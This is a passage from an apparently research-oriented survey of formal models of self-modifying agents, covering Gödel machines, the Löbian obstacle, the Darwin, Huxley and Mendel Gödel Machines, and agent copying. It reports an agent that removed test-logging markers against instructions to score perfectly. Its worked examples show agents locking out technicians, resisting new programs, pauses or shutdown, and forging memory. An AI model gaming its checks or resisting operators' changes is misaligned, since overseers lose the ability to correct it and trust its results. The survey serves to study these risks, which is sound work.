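Changes to the agent's code fit this framework only indirectly, as corruption of its actions. Temporary damage is the easier case, because the agent can observe its mistakes, recover, and avoid the cause in future. After a permanent overwrite, the agent's choices no longer affect its actions, so it cannot use anything it learns from the event. It could avoid an overwrite only by generalising from milder incidents or from what has happened to other machines.

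### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also makes the agent predict its own actions, but its aim is to explain how learning agents can predict one another. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent's predictions of its own actions form its self-model.

The framework assumes that every finite history has a positive probability and that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. The first assumption is easy to satisfy by including one universe that behaves completely at random. The second is much harder to satisfy when several agents learn about each other. If one agent adds another's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, and the other agent then has to add that new policy, and so on without end. Reflective oracles are one way out of this regress.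 The paper also proves that an alternative exists, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

Its main result is that agents satisfying these assumptions come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Such agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent that reasons evidentially cooperates if it believes the probability that the other will make the same choice is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate, whereas defecting is always better for an agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

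A universe can describe a change to the agent's code, such as one that makes the agent repeat a single action forever after technicians open its case. The self-model can also learn to expect such changes. But the paper's definition of a best response ignores these expectations because it replaces the self-model with the policy the agent is choosing, so the agent plans as if it will control all its later actions. In the cleaning example, it would value the radioactive room at 1 and go in, as AIXI does. Wyeth's rule avoids this error by using the agent's predictions of its own actions for every step after the next one. The paper also describes agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. These could avoid the error beyond that point if they used the self-model to predict their remaining actions.

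Neither approach, in its basic form, keeps the missing probability that represents death in AIXI. Wyeth's oracle machines give probabilities for what comes next that sum to 1, and the other paper defines its universes as complete probability distributions. To represent an end to the agent's observations, designers would have to add a death observation and choose its reward. With a reward of 0, the agent would treat death as AIXI does, so its preference would still depend on whether the rewards for living are positive or negative.

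## The Gödel machine and rewriting by proof

Wyeth's cleaning robot learns how radiation affects its actions by making mistakes. A Gödel machine, by contrast, changes its own code only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) at IDSIA, the institute where Ring also worked, and restated it in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009). He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements about their own provability.

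### The initial program and its axioms

A Gödel machine has a single life of T steps. Its state s contains everything in its storage, including its program p, its inputs and its outputs. At each step the hardware computes

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

where Env is the state of the environment. The usual utility function is the expected sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the machine's life, but designers can use any function that they can write formally.

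The initial program has two parts, which share the computer's time. A problem solver, such as an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, interacts with the environment. A proof searcher looks for better code, which may replace either part, including the searcher itself. The designers give the searcher several kinds of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state.
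- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs, for example to a certain set of probability distributions.
- Reward and utility axioms define the value of inputs, the cost of computations and the overall goal.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of storage at step 1, including the program itself.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and logic.

The program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own source code. The machine can also read part of its storage and add the time-stamped contents to its theorems, so an input such as a temperature reading can become a premise in a proof.

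### One rewrite from start to finish

The searcher tries to produce two things together: a candidate program called switchprog, which may overwrite any part of p, and a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit starts at 0. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine runs switchprog; otherwise it keeps running its present program and searching. The theorem therefore states that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

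In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best policy is to press a lever forever, but the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose that the machine lives for 1,000,000 steps, that each press earns 1, that no step can earn more, and that the set-up phase lasts until step 900,000. A rewrite could then proceed as follows:

1. The searcher tests a small program, called a proof technique, which writes a switchprog that replaces the problem solver with a lever-pressing loop.
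2. The proof technique builds a proof line by line. It can only add axioms, apply rules of inference and record observations, so an invalid step cannot enter the proof.
3. It derives the value of switching at step 12,000. The replacement takes 100 steps and every later step earns 1, for a total of 987,900.
4. It derives a limit on the value of continuing. The set-up phase earns nothing, and the machine would need at least 500 more steps to check and install any other program, so it could earn at most 987,500.
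5. The last line of the proof is now a target theorem. An instruction called check() confirms its form, makes sure that step 12,000 is still far enough away, and sets the switchbit to 1.
6. When step 12,000 has passed, the machine runs switchprog, which overwrites the problem solver.

The fourth step makes the test demanding. The old problem solver would have earned only 100,000 by itself, but the proof must also show that the new program does better than every program the machine might install later.

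The loop has no use for a proof searcher, so switchprog may delete that too. Schmidhuber accepts that in some "uninteresting environments" the machine does best by becoming dumb, and he writes in his essay *2006* (2007) that rewrites that destroy the proof searcher can be optimal. A Gödel machine would therefore accept a Simpleton Gambit if it could prove the offer was genuine. In other environments it might prove that it should spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. It can change its utility function only if the change is better according to its current one, as with the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues.

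### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem holds if the designers can formalise the utility function and the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine has proved a target theorem, running the present switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another switchprog.

The proof relies on the fact that the option of leaving the switchbit at 0 already includes every program the searcher might find later. If one of them made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber reasons that consistent axioms would not have proved it. By the same argument, a proof that one rewrite is useful also covers all later rewrites that the first one makes possible.

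The guarantee requires axioms that are true of the machine and its surroundings, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms assign a reward of 1 to a lever that actually delivers 0, the machine may never derive a contradiction, but it will install a useless program.

"Globally optimal" also has a limited meaning. The theorem compares switching with waiting, given the present searcher, and not switchprog with every possible program. A better program may exist whose advantage has no proof, or none that the machine could find in its lifetime. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But people often adopt improvements without proof, after trying them out.

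### The cost of finding a proof

The initial searcher gives each proof technique time in proportion to its prior probability. In phase i, it runs every technique w with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱ · P(w) steps. If the programming language has two instructions, a technique of 10 instructions has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. If that technique needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it first gets enough time in phase 20, when its share is 1,024 steps. The phases up to and including phase 20 take about 2 million steps in total.

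The search therefore takes roughly 2,000 times as long as the successful technique would by itself. This factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof, which is why Schmidhuber describes the search as having an optimal order of complexity. But it doubles with each extra instruction in the technique. A technique of 100 instructions has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the search could not find it in practice, even if the technique itself ran quickly.

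Orseau told MIRI that he finds the Gödel machine a very nice design but has two objections. One is that Schmidhuber has not formalised it enough to establish whether and how it works. Schmidhuber specifies the instructions and the types of axiom in detail but does not write out a complete axiom system for any machine. He leaves open at the end which theorems designers should supply so that the searcher does not have to prove them from scratch.

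Orseau also objects to the amount of computation the search requires. An ordinary search over programs runs each candidate and checks its output, but a Gödel machine must also search for a proof about each one. He estimates "very roughly" that this turns exponential time into double-exponential time. The estimate does not quite fit Schmidhuber's searcher, in which one proof technique produces both the candidate and the proof, so the search time is exponential in the length of that technique. But there is no limit on how long the technique must be, and Orseau points out that an improvement at an unknown future step is especially hard to prove. He suggests allowing only proofs that simulate the future up to some horizon, and remarks that this would begin to look like an approximation of AIXI.

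### Can a Gödel machine predict changes that others make?

In Schmidhuber's general definition, the function F computes the machine's next state from both the machine and the environment, so the environment could in principle alter any part of storage, including the program. The definition therefore does not support Orseau and Ring's claim that a Gödel machine cannot predict outside changes to its code "even in principle".

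The version Schmidhuber works out in detail comes closer to what Orseau and Ring describe. Its hardware axioms specify how storage other than the inputs changes, and new inputs arrive only when the program requests them. If these axioms cover all of the program's storage, the machine can prove that nobody will ever overwrite its code.

Designers could write different axioms, however. Schmidhuber notes that all physical hardware makes errors and that a realistic Gödel machine should therefore reason about their probability. Suppose that 10,000 steps remain, each with a reward of 1, and that a technician is about to open the machine's case. The axioms give a 10% chance that this will replace the program with one that earns nothing. If the case stays unlocked, the expected reward is 9,000. A program that spends 50 unrewarded steps locking it has an expected reward of 9,950, so the machine could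 prove that it should install that program. Orseau and Ring's claim therefore holds for a machine with the standard axioms but not for every Gödel machine.

Orseau and Ring allow one exception, in which outsiders could propose new code with a proof that it is better, and the machine could adopt the code after checking the proof. They call this a restricted form of external modification. The machine can refuse this kind of modification, unlike the technician's.

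| | Gödel machine | Space-embedded agent | Space-time-embedded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change the code | The machine itself | The agent proposes new code; the environment determines what replaces the old code | The environment, which also computes the agent's own changes |
| Test for a change | A proof that switching now is better than further search | None built in; the formula scores the first program by everything that follows | None built in; the formula scores the first program by everything that follows |
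| Computer | Its own hardware, which the axioms describe | An external oracle with unlimited speed | The environment, which determines how much computing the agent gets |
| Predicting outside changes | Possible only for changes that the axioms allow | Possible in principle | Possible if the first program, or what it becomes, can model them |

If the axioms leave out outside changes, the machine can prove contradictions as well as fail to predict those changes. Suppose radiation sets a bit in storage to 1, although the hardware axioms imply that it is 0. If the machine reads the bit and records its value as a theorem, its theorems contradict each other. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for a program that erases everything. Schmidhuber observes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an unlikely observation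 does not contradict an uncertain prediction.

Requiring proof also does not stop the machine from deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would still use a delusion box. If its utility is the sum of its reward inputs, a proof that the box will supply the maximum reward justifies using it. The rule that any new utility function must be justified by the present one does not prevent this, because the box changes only the function's inputs. Designers could instead define utility on the state of the environment, which Schmidhuber's notation allows, but they would then face the specification problems that Hibbard's proposal raises.

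### The Löbian obstacle

Even with true axioms and reliable hardware, a machine that relies on proof has trouble trusting its successors. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust, called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise.

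The agent treats its successor as part of the environment, so an action may include leaving new code for the next step. Anyone who trusts the axioms can see that this design does at least as well as the fallback policy. But the agent itself runs into difficulty when it tries to use that argument to approve a successor with the same design.

Suppose the fallback action will be worth 0.5 tomorrow. The agent would have to reason as follows:

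1. Tomorrow the successor will take either the fallback action or an action that it has proved to be worth at least 0.5.
2. If whatever the successor proves is true, it will get at least 0.5 in either case.
3. To approve the successor, the agent must therefore prove that the successor's proofs lead only to true conclusions.
4. If both use the same axioms, the agent must prove this about its own axioms, which implies proving that they are consistent.
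5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes the problem more precise. If a system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then the system can already prove the statement. An agent that could trust its own proofs about every action would therefore have a proof that every action, however harmful, is at least as good as the fallback. Because it can't have this trust, the agent has to reject a successor that its designers could approve with a few lines of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described this difficulty in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle.

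Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a second one. A target theorem must show that switching is strictly better than continuing. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out that continuing would lead it to an invalid "proof" in favour of what happens to be the best possible program. It therefore cannot prove that switching now is better.

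The lever example avoids both problems. The new program just presses the lever, so its value does not depend on later proofs. By waiting, the machine loses at least 400 steps of reward, even if it later installs the best possible program. The obstacle affects rewrites whose value depends on what the machine will prove afterwards.

One of Schmidhuber's simplest examples, making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, seems to be of this kind. He suggests that the benefit may be easy to prove. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine can't prove that they will be without trusting its future proofs. The optimality theorem doesn't help, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the designers can assume but the machine can't prove.

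### The procrastination paradox

An obvious response is to add an axiom that lets the agent trust its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong with an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step the agent can press it or wait, and if it waits, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons:

1. If it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again.
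2. It trusts its future proofs, so the button will get pressed in either case.
3. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing the button now.

The agent waits. At the next step it goes through the same reasoning and waits again, so it never presses the button.

This particular argument would fail if delay made pressing the button less valuable. If each step of waiting reduced the value by 10%, pressing now would be worth 1 and waiting at most 0.9. But axioms which imply that everything provable from them is true are inconsistent, so they would still yield a proof in favour of waiting.

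An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot take the second step. It cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents the paradox, and a good remedy has to remove the obstacle without bringing the paradox back. Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough. Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the obstacle, but according to Fallenstein and Soares it has almost the same paradox.

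### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is for each successor to use weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

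A more promising remedy uses an infinite sequence of theories, each trusting the next, so the agent never runs out of theories. The trust covers only statements that a computer-checkable condition holds at every time step, such as "up to step n, the agent has not destroyed the world". It does not cover the statement that somebody will eventually press a button, because no finite wait could refute it.

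Fallenstein and Soares adapt this remedy to discounted utility. To compare a new action with the fallback, the agent adds the new action's utility over some number of steps to the most utility it could still gain afterwards. This total must be at least as large as the utility the fallback would have gained by any given step. Each comparison is a finite calculation, provided that the utilities and discount factors are computable fractions. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs of the general claim and approve an unlimited series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

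### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, drop the requirement for proof because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help one language model but hinder another. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. The agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well. It archives every new agent that runs and can still edit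 code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with some components removed.

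| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a system that always kept the better of parent and child would have abandoned that line.

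Choosing the highest score among many agents also tends to exaggerate the gain. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent's scores on the two sets were almost equal. The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent selected on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the gain with the same model was only 1.2 percentage points, or about three tasks.

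### Later systems

The Huxley–Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the system chooses which agent to modify. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it addresses a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. The system therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 30 of 40. A has the better individual score, but its clade has solved only 22 of 60 tasks, while B's has solved 38 of 60. The system is therefore more likely to produce new agents from B. It chooses partly at random so that agents with few results can still be chosen.

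Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true potential of every clade could simulate a Gödel machine. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes their measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. In practice, the system can only estimate a clade's potential from the descendants it has tested, so the theorem provides no guarantee for any particular change.

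*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the evidence behind each change. Earlier systems showed an agent the record of one failed task. This system can also show it records of its own work on several tasks, or of another agent's work on the same task. If a task depends on four components and one is faulty, a single failure doesn't show which one. If a second failed task shares two of those components and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that such comparisons raise the chance of fixing a fault. The proof assumes that the comparisons are sound, but comparing two failures with different causes could point to the wrong component.

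Their system raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine on a staged subset of SWE-bench, and 56.7% for the Huxley–Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a set of 60 tasks. Scores like these can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems used different language models.

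### Which guarantees testing gives up

A target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, including all its later rewrites, whereas a benchmark measures current performance on a sample of tasks. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, but the mismatch that the Huxley–Gödel Machine addresses is evidence that this can be wrong. Individual changes also don't have to be improvements. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench experiment kept the basic ability to edit code.

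A test can also reward a change that defeats the test's purpose. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to fix a fault in which the language model wrote the results of tests it had never run. They detected the fault with markers that the agent's program logged whenever the model actually used a tool. If the model wrote the markers itself, it was imitating tool use. One agent removed the logging of these markers, against instructions, and received a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the code that calculated the score, and found that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

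AIDE², another recent system, accepts a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. Hiding the evaluation makes cheating harder, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent cheated without seeing how its score was calculated. Requiring proof would not necessarily have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the same score as its utility function would also remove the markers if it could prove that doing so raised the score. The proof guarantees improvement only by the machine's own utility function, which may not be the one its designers wanted.

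Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. But it requires running the changed agent first. Schmidhuber points out that a machine with a single life could test only one lifelong policy, because the test would use up its whole life. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using short tasks that they can repeat in an isolated environment. An agent that destroys its own ability to edit code ends only its own branch, because the agents cannot change the archive, the language model or the program that selects and tests them.

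Some systems remove part of this protection. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A bad change to that procedure could spoil every later change. Zhang and colleagues leave letting their system edit its own selection process to future work. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

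## What the models predict about changes of hardware, code and memory

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives change themselves, but engineers make most changes to AI systems from outside, for instance when they move a system to another server, install a new version or delete some of its data. An agent that knows about such a change in advance might help with it, ignore it or try to prevent it. The models give different answers for six kinds of change:

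- The same program runs on another machine of the same speed.
- The same program runs on a faster or slower machine.
- Another program takes its place but acts identically in every situation.
- A program with another goal takes its place.
- Someone edits the agent's memory and leaves its code alone.
- Someone stops the agent and later restores its code and memory exactly.

In this section, an agent resists a change if it would give up some utility to prevent it, welcomes a change if it would give up some utility to bring it about, and is indifferent if it would do neither. Comparing the value of the agent's future with and without the change shows which of these applies. Unless stated otherwise, the agent knows what the change will do.

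### Another machine

The 2011 model of Ring and Orseau has no term for the machine that runs the agent. The inner environment stores the code, and the external oracle runs it instantly and without errors. Suppose operators move an agent from server A to server B, which gets one action in ten wrong. The survival agent's utility depends only on whether its code is still c₀, so it values ten steps on either server at 10. The reward-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents assume they will take whatever actions their code computes, so they also value the two servers equally. All three agents are indifferent to the move only because the model can't describe the difference between the servers.

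A modeller can represent some faults as events in the environment. For example, the environment could replace one in ten of the oracle's actions with a random one whenever the code is on server B. A reward-seeking agent that knew this would prefer server A if the errors reduced its reward. This method can represent faults in the agent's actions but not limits on its computation, because the oracle always completes the whole calculation before acting.

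Processor speed is a limit of that kind. It makes no difference to an agent that plans instantly. The 2011 models therefore provide no evidence on whether an agent would try to take over more computers to think faster.

A Gödel machine has axioms that describe its hardware. Orseau and Ring therefore overstate the Gödel machine's limits when they remark in a footnote that neither it nor AIXI, as currently defined, can predict or control the effects of its actions on the device that computes it.

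Suppose a Gödel machine has 1,000 seconds left and earns a reward of 1 per second. Technicians offer a processor that would double its earnings, but the installation takes 100 seconds, during which it earns nothing. Accepting now is worth 900 × 2 = 1,800, accepting one second later is worth 1,799, and refusing is worth 1,000. If the axioms rule out anything better, the machine can prove that it should accept now. With fewer than 200 seconds left, it would lose more reward during the installation than it gained afterward. If the technicians instead planned to install a processor half as fast, the machine could expect only 900 × 0.5 = 450, so it would do better to spend 50 seconds locking its case to keep them out, and earn 950.

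The machine cannot prove that it would gain from moving to a processor of the same speed, because there is no gain, so it has no reason to seek or prevent the move. But the move can harm it later if its hardware axioms describe only the old processor. Those axioms may be false of the new one, which would make the machine's proofs about its own behaviour unreliable.

### The problem with the external oracle

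Statement 6 is the claim that a reward-seeking agent behaves like a survival agent under certain conditions. It is the closest these papers come to predicting that an ordinary reinforcement learner would resist being switched off. But the threat in its argument is that the environment will overwrite the agent's code with a simpleton's. The oracle runs whatever code the environment returns, so the model has no case where the agent's code is intact but not run.

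A real computer can store an agent's code without running it. Suppose operators save the code to a disc, cut the power and never restart the agent. If the survival agent's utility function counts stored code, the agent scores 1 at every later step and has no reason to resist being switched off forever. If the function counts only running code, the agent scores 0 and resists. Ring and Orseau did not have to choose between these readings, because in their model the stored code always runs. Inferring that the agent resists being switched off from the fact that it resists overwriting therefore requires an added premise that only running code counts.

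Martin and colleagues' treatment of death as missing probability also leads to this conclusion for the reward-seeking agent. If switching the machine off ends the agent's observations, AIXI values that outcome at 0 and avoids it, provided its rewards are positive. This argument does not use Statement 6 or the delusion box, and it fails if the designers shift the rewards below 0.

The space-time-embedded model of 2012 includes the hardware, because the environment computes the agent. Orseau and Ring illustrate it with a pattern that needs protection from gliders, but the utility function in that example directly rewards the pattern's survival, and they prove nothing about agents with other goals.

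No one could prove that optimal embedded agents resist new hardware without restricting either the worlds or the goals. Suppose technicians are about to replace a robot's computer, and the utility function counts the parcels the robot delivers. In a world where the new computer raises deliveries from 50 to 90 a day, the optimal first program under the formula lets the technicians in. If the new computer instead lowers deliveries to 10, the optimal program keeps them out.

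The arguments about survival come from models in which new hardware has no effect. The more realistic model, in which hardware matters, has no theorem about whether an agent would resist a change of hardware. Anyone who cites this literature as evidence that an advanced agent would prevent the replacement of its computer is therefore applying the survival arguments outside the models they were made for.

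### Another program

The 2011 model is better suited to changes of code. The survival agent scores 0 from the moment its code changes at all, so it resists equally a new version that acts identically and a program with the opposite goal.

Everitt and colleagues considered a utility function that penalises every modification, as an easy way to prevent dangerous self-modification. They decided against it because their realistic agents are safe without the penalty, and because some modifications are useful, such as faster code that leaves behaviour essentially unchanged. They add that it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only useful modifications. Their theorem assumes that utility does not depend on modifications, so it doesn't cover the survival agent.

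A reward-seeking agent is indifferent to replacing its program with one that acts identically, as long as the environment rewards both programs equally. Equal reward is an extra assumption in a model where the environment can read the code and reward the two programs differently.

The knowledge-seeking agent in the 2011 model may welcome a replacement of its code. Each of its observations includes the program that the environment has just installed, so the installation itself can be informative. Suppose operators will install one of eight versions that act identically and that the agent's prior makes equally likely. Whichever version arrives, seven eighths of the remaining weight disappears. The agent would welcome this replacement because it would learn as much as it would from three yes-or-no experiments. The later knowledge-seeking agent, which maximises information gain, would welcome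 it only if the choice of version revealed something about the world, which a choice made by rolling a die would not.

A reward-seeking agent judges a new program with a different goal by how much reward that program will collect, because the agent's planning formula keeps counting rewards after the replacement. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.8 per step, and its operators plan to install a program that tries to save electricity and happens to earn 0.5. Over ten steps the robot expects 8 if it keeps its program and 5 if it does not, so it would give up as much as 3 units of reward to prevent the change. If the new program earned 0.9, the robot would prefer the change.

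Similarly, a knowledge-seeking agent resists a new program that would learn less and welcomes one that would learn more, even if the new program gathers information only as a by-product. A Gödel machine also judges a new program by its present utility function, but it needs a proof before it acts. If it can't prove that locking its case is better than leaving it open, it carries on as before, even if the new program would in fact do very badly by that utility function.

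### Edited memories and pauses

An agent can take precautions against an undetectable memory edit only if it foresees the edit. In the 2011 models, nobody can edit the memory. The agents in Orseau and Ring's 2012 memory model never consider that their memory might change, so they take no precautions. A survival agent in that model would take none even if it foresaw the edit, because its code is safe and it scores 1 at every step whatever happens to its memory.

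If a knowledge-seeking agent could instead foresee edits, its choice would depend on which history its utility function scores. If the function scores what really happened, deleting a record takes away no utility the agent already has, and the agent objects only because it will choose worse experiments afterwards. If the function scores the memory, deleting five of ten yes-or-no answers makes ρ(h) 32 times as large, so the agent has a strong reason to resist.

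But a utility function that scores the memory also gives the agent a reason to forge it. A false record of 20 random bits leaves about 2⁻²⁰ of the original weight, while ten genuine answers leave 2⁻¹⁰. The agent would prefer the false record because it would appear to have learned more. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box because it cannot fake knowledge through its inputs, and an editable memory would remove that protection.

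A false entry among a Gödel machine's stored theorems could lead to a harmful rewrite of its code, so the machine benefits from protecting them. It can work this out only if its axioms include the possibility of outside edits to the theorems.

The models don't specify whether time passes for an agent while it is paused. For example, a reward-seeking agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that earns 0.5 per step values its future rewards at 5. Suppose engineers are about to stop it for three steps and then restore it exactly. If discounting continues during the pause, the agent values its future rewards at 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.65, and would sacrifice up to about 1.35 of reward to avoid the pause. If only the agent's own steps count, the value is still 5 and the agent is indifferent to the pause.

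The other cases depend on the same question. If the pause counts towards the ten steps, a knowledge-seeking agent that cares about its knowledge ten steps from now can run only seven experiments instead of ten. A survival agent loses three points if its code is missing during the pause and none if the code stays in place. A Gödel machine with a life of T steps loses part of that life only if the pause counts towards T under its axioms. Even if an agent loses nothing by its own count, the world may change during the pause. For example, somebody else may take the reward the agent was about to collect.

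### The predictions together

In the table, × marks a change that the agent's model cannot express, and † marks an answer that depends on an assumption the model leaves open. The answers for the first three agents use the 2011 model, except those for edited memory, which use the 2012 memory model.

| Change | Survival agent | Reward-seeking agent | Knowledge-seeking agent | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
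| Same program, another machine | × | × | × | Indifferent if it gains nothing † |
| Faster or slower machine | × | × | × | Welcomes a faster one if the gain exceeds the cost † |
| Program that acts identically | Resists | Indifferent † | Welcomes it if it cannot predict the version; otherwise indifferent † | Indifferent † |
| Program with another goal | Resists | Resists if the program would earn less | Resists if the program would learn less | Resists if it can prove that resisting is better † |
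| Edited memory | Indifferent | Takes no precautions | Takes no precautions | Protects its records if its axioms allow for edits † |
| Pause with exact restoration | Resists if its code is missing meanwhile † | Resists if the missed steps count † | Resists if the missed steps count † | Resists if the pause uses up its life † |

Every entry for the Gödel machine has a dagger because Schmidhuber leaves the choice of axioms to the designers. Only the survival agent resists both kinds of new program unconditionally, because its utility function is defined to make it do so.

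### Copying an agent to another place

In two 2014 papers, Orseau comes closer to the question of moving a program by asking whether an agent would agree to be copied to another place if the original will disappear. *The Multi-slot Framework* (in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014) sets out the model, and *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) uses it for two thought experiments. Orseau starts from an old puzzle about personal identity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons*. If a device scans a person, takes the body apart and rebuilds it elsewhere, is the result the same person?

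A slot is a numbered memory space that can hold one agent. One can think of it as a robot body or a computer. In each cycle, every agent outputs an action. The environment then copies the contents of slots to other slots, all at once. An agent stays in its slot only if the environment copies that slot to itself, and otherwise it disappears from the slot. Finally, the environment gives each remaining agent an observation. Agents don't know their slot numbers unless an observation reveals them.

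Orseau simplifies the model by making the environment's response to each agent depend only on that agent's own history and the slot numbers involved. Copies therefore cannot interact. The model can't describe two copies that share work or compete for one machine, because nobody had worked out how universal agents should reason about one another.

In the ordinary model, an agent's future observations are simply the ones it receives next. Once there can be several copies, this is no longer a definition. The multi-slot paper lists many candidates, including the observations of all the copies, of the first copy only, of the copies that receive the lowest reward, or of every agent with the same history, whether or not they have a common origin. Orseau develops three:

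- A copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies. At each step it divides the weight equally among the new copies.
- A static slot-centred agent counts only the rewards in one slot fixed in advance, much as someone might care about the balance of one particular bank account.
- A dynamic slot-centred agent counts only the rewards in the slot it occupies now, which it may have to estimate. If two slots hold agents with identical histories, each agent gives a probability of 1/2 to being in either.

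Orseau calls the copy-centred agent a "contentist", because its identity depends on the information it contains, and the slot-centred agents "locationists".

The dynamic agent must also plan around successors whose aims can differ slightly from its own. Suppose it knows that it is in slot 1, and the environment is about to copy it to slots 1 and 2 and show both copies the same thing. The agent cares only about slot 1, but its successor there won't know which slot it is in, so it will act for the benefit of both. Orseau builds this difference into the value function so that the agent's predictions of its later behaviour match what it will do.

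### Cutting, pasting and deleting

In the simpler thought experiment, there is never more than one agent, and the environment offers it a reward of R if it moves to the next slot and R′ if it stays. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is greater than R′. The dynamic slot-centred agent stays whenever R′ is greater than 0, however large R is, because moving would leave no agent in its present slot to receive a reward.

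With a discount factor of 0.9, R = 1 and R′ = 0.01, the copy-centred agent values always moving at 10 and always staying at 0.1. The dynamic agent values moving at 0 and staying at 0.1, but if somebody moved it anyway, it would then care about its new slot. The static agent's value function counts only futures in which it has always been in its chosen slot, so if it knew that it had moved, it would value every action at 0.

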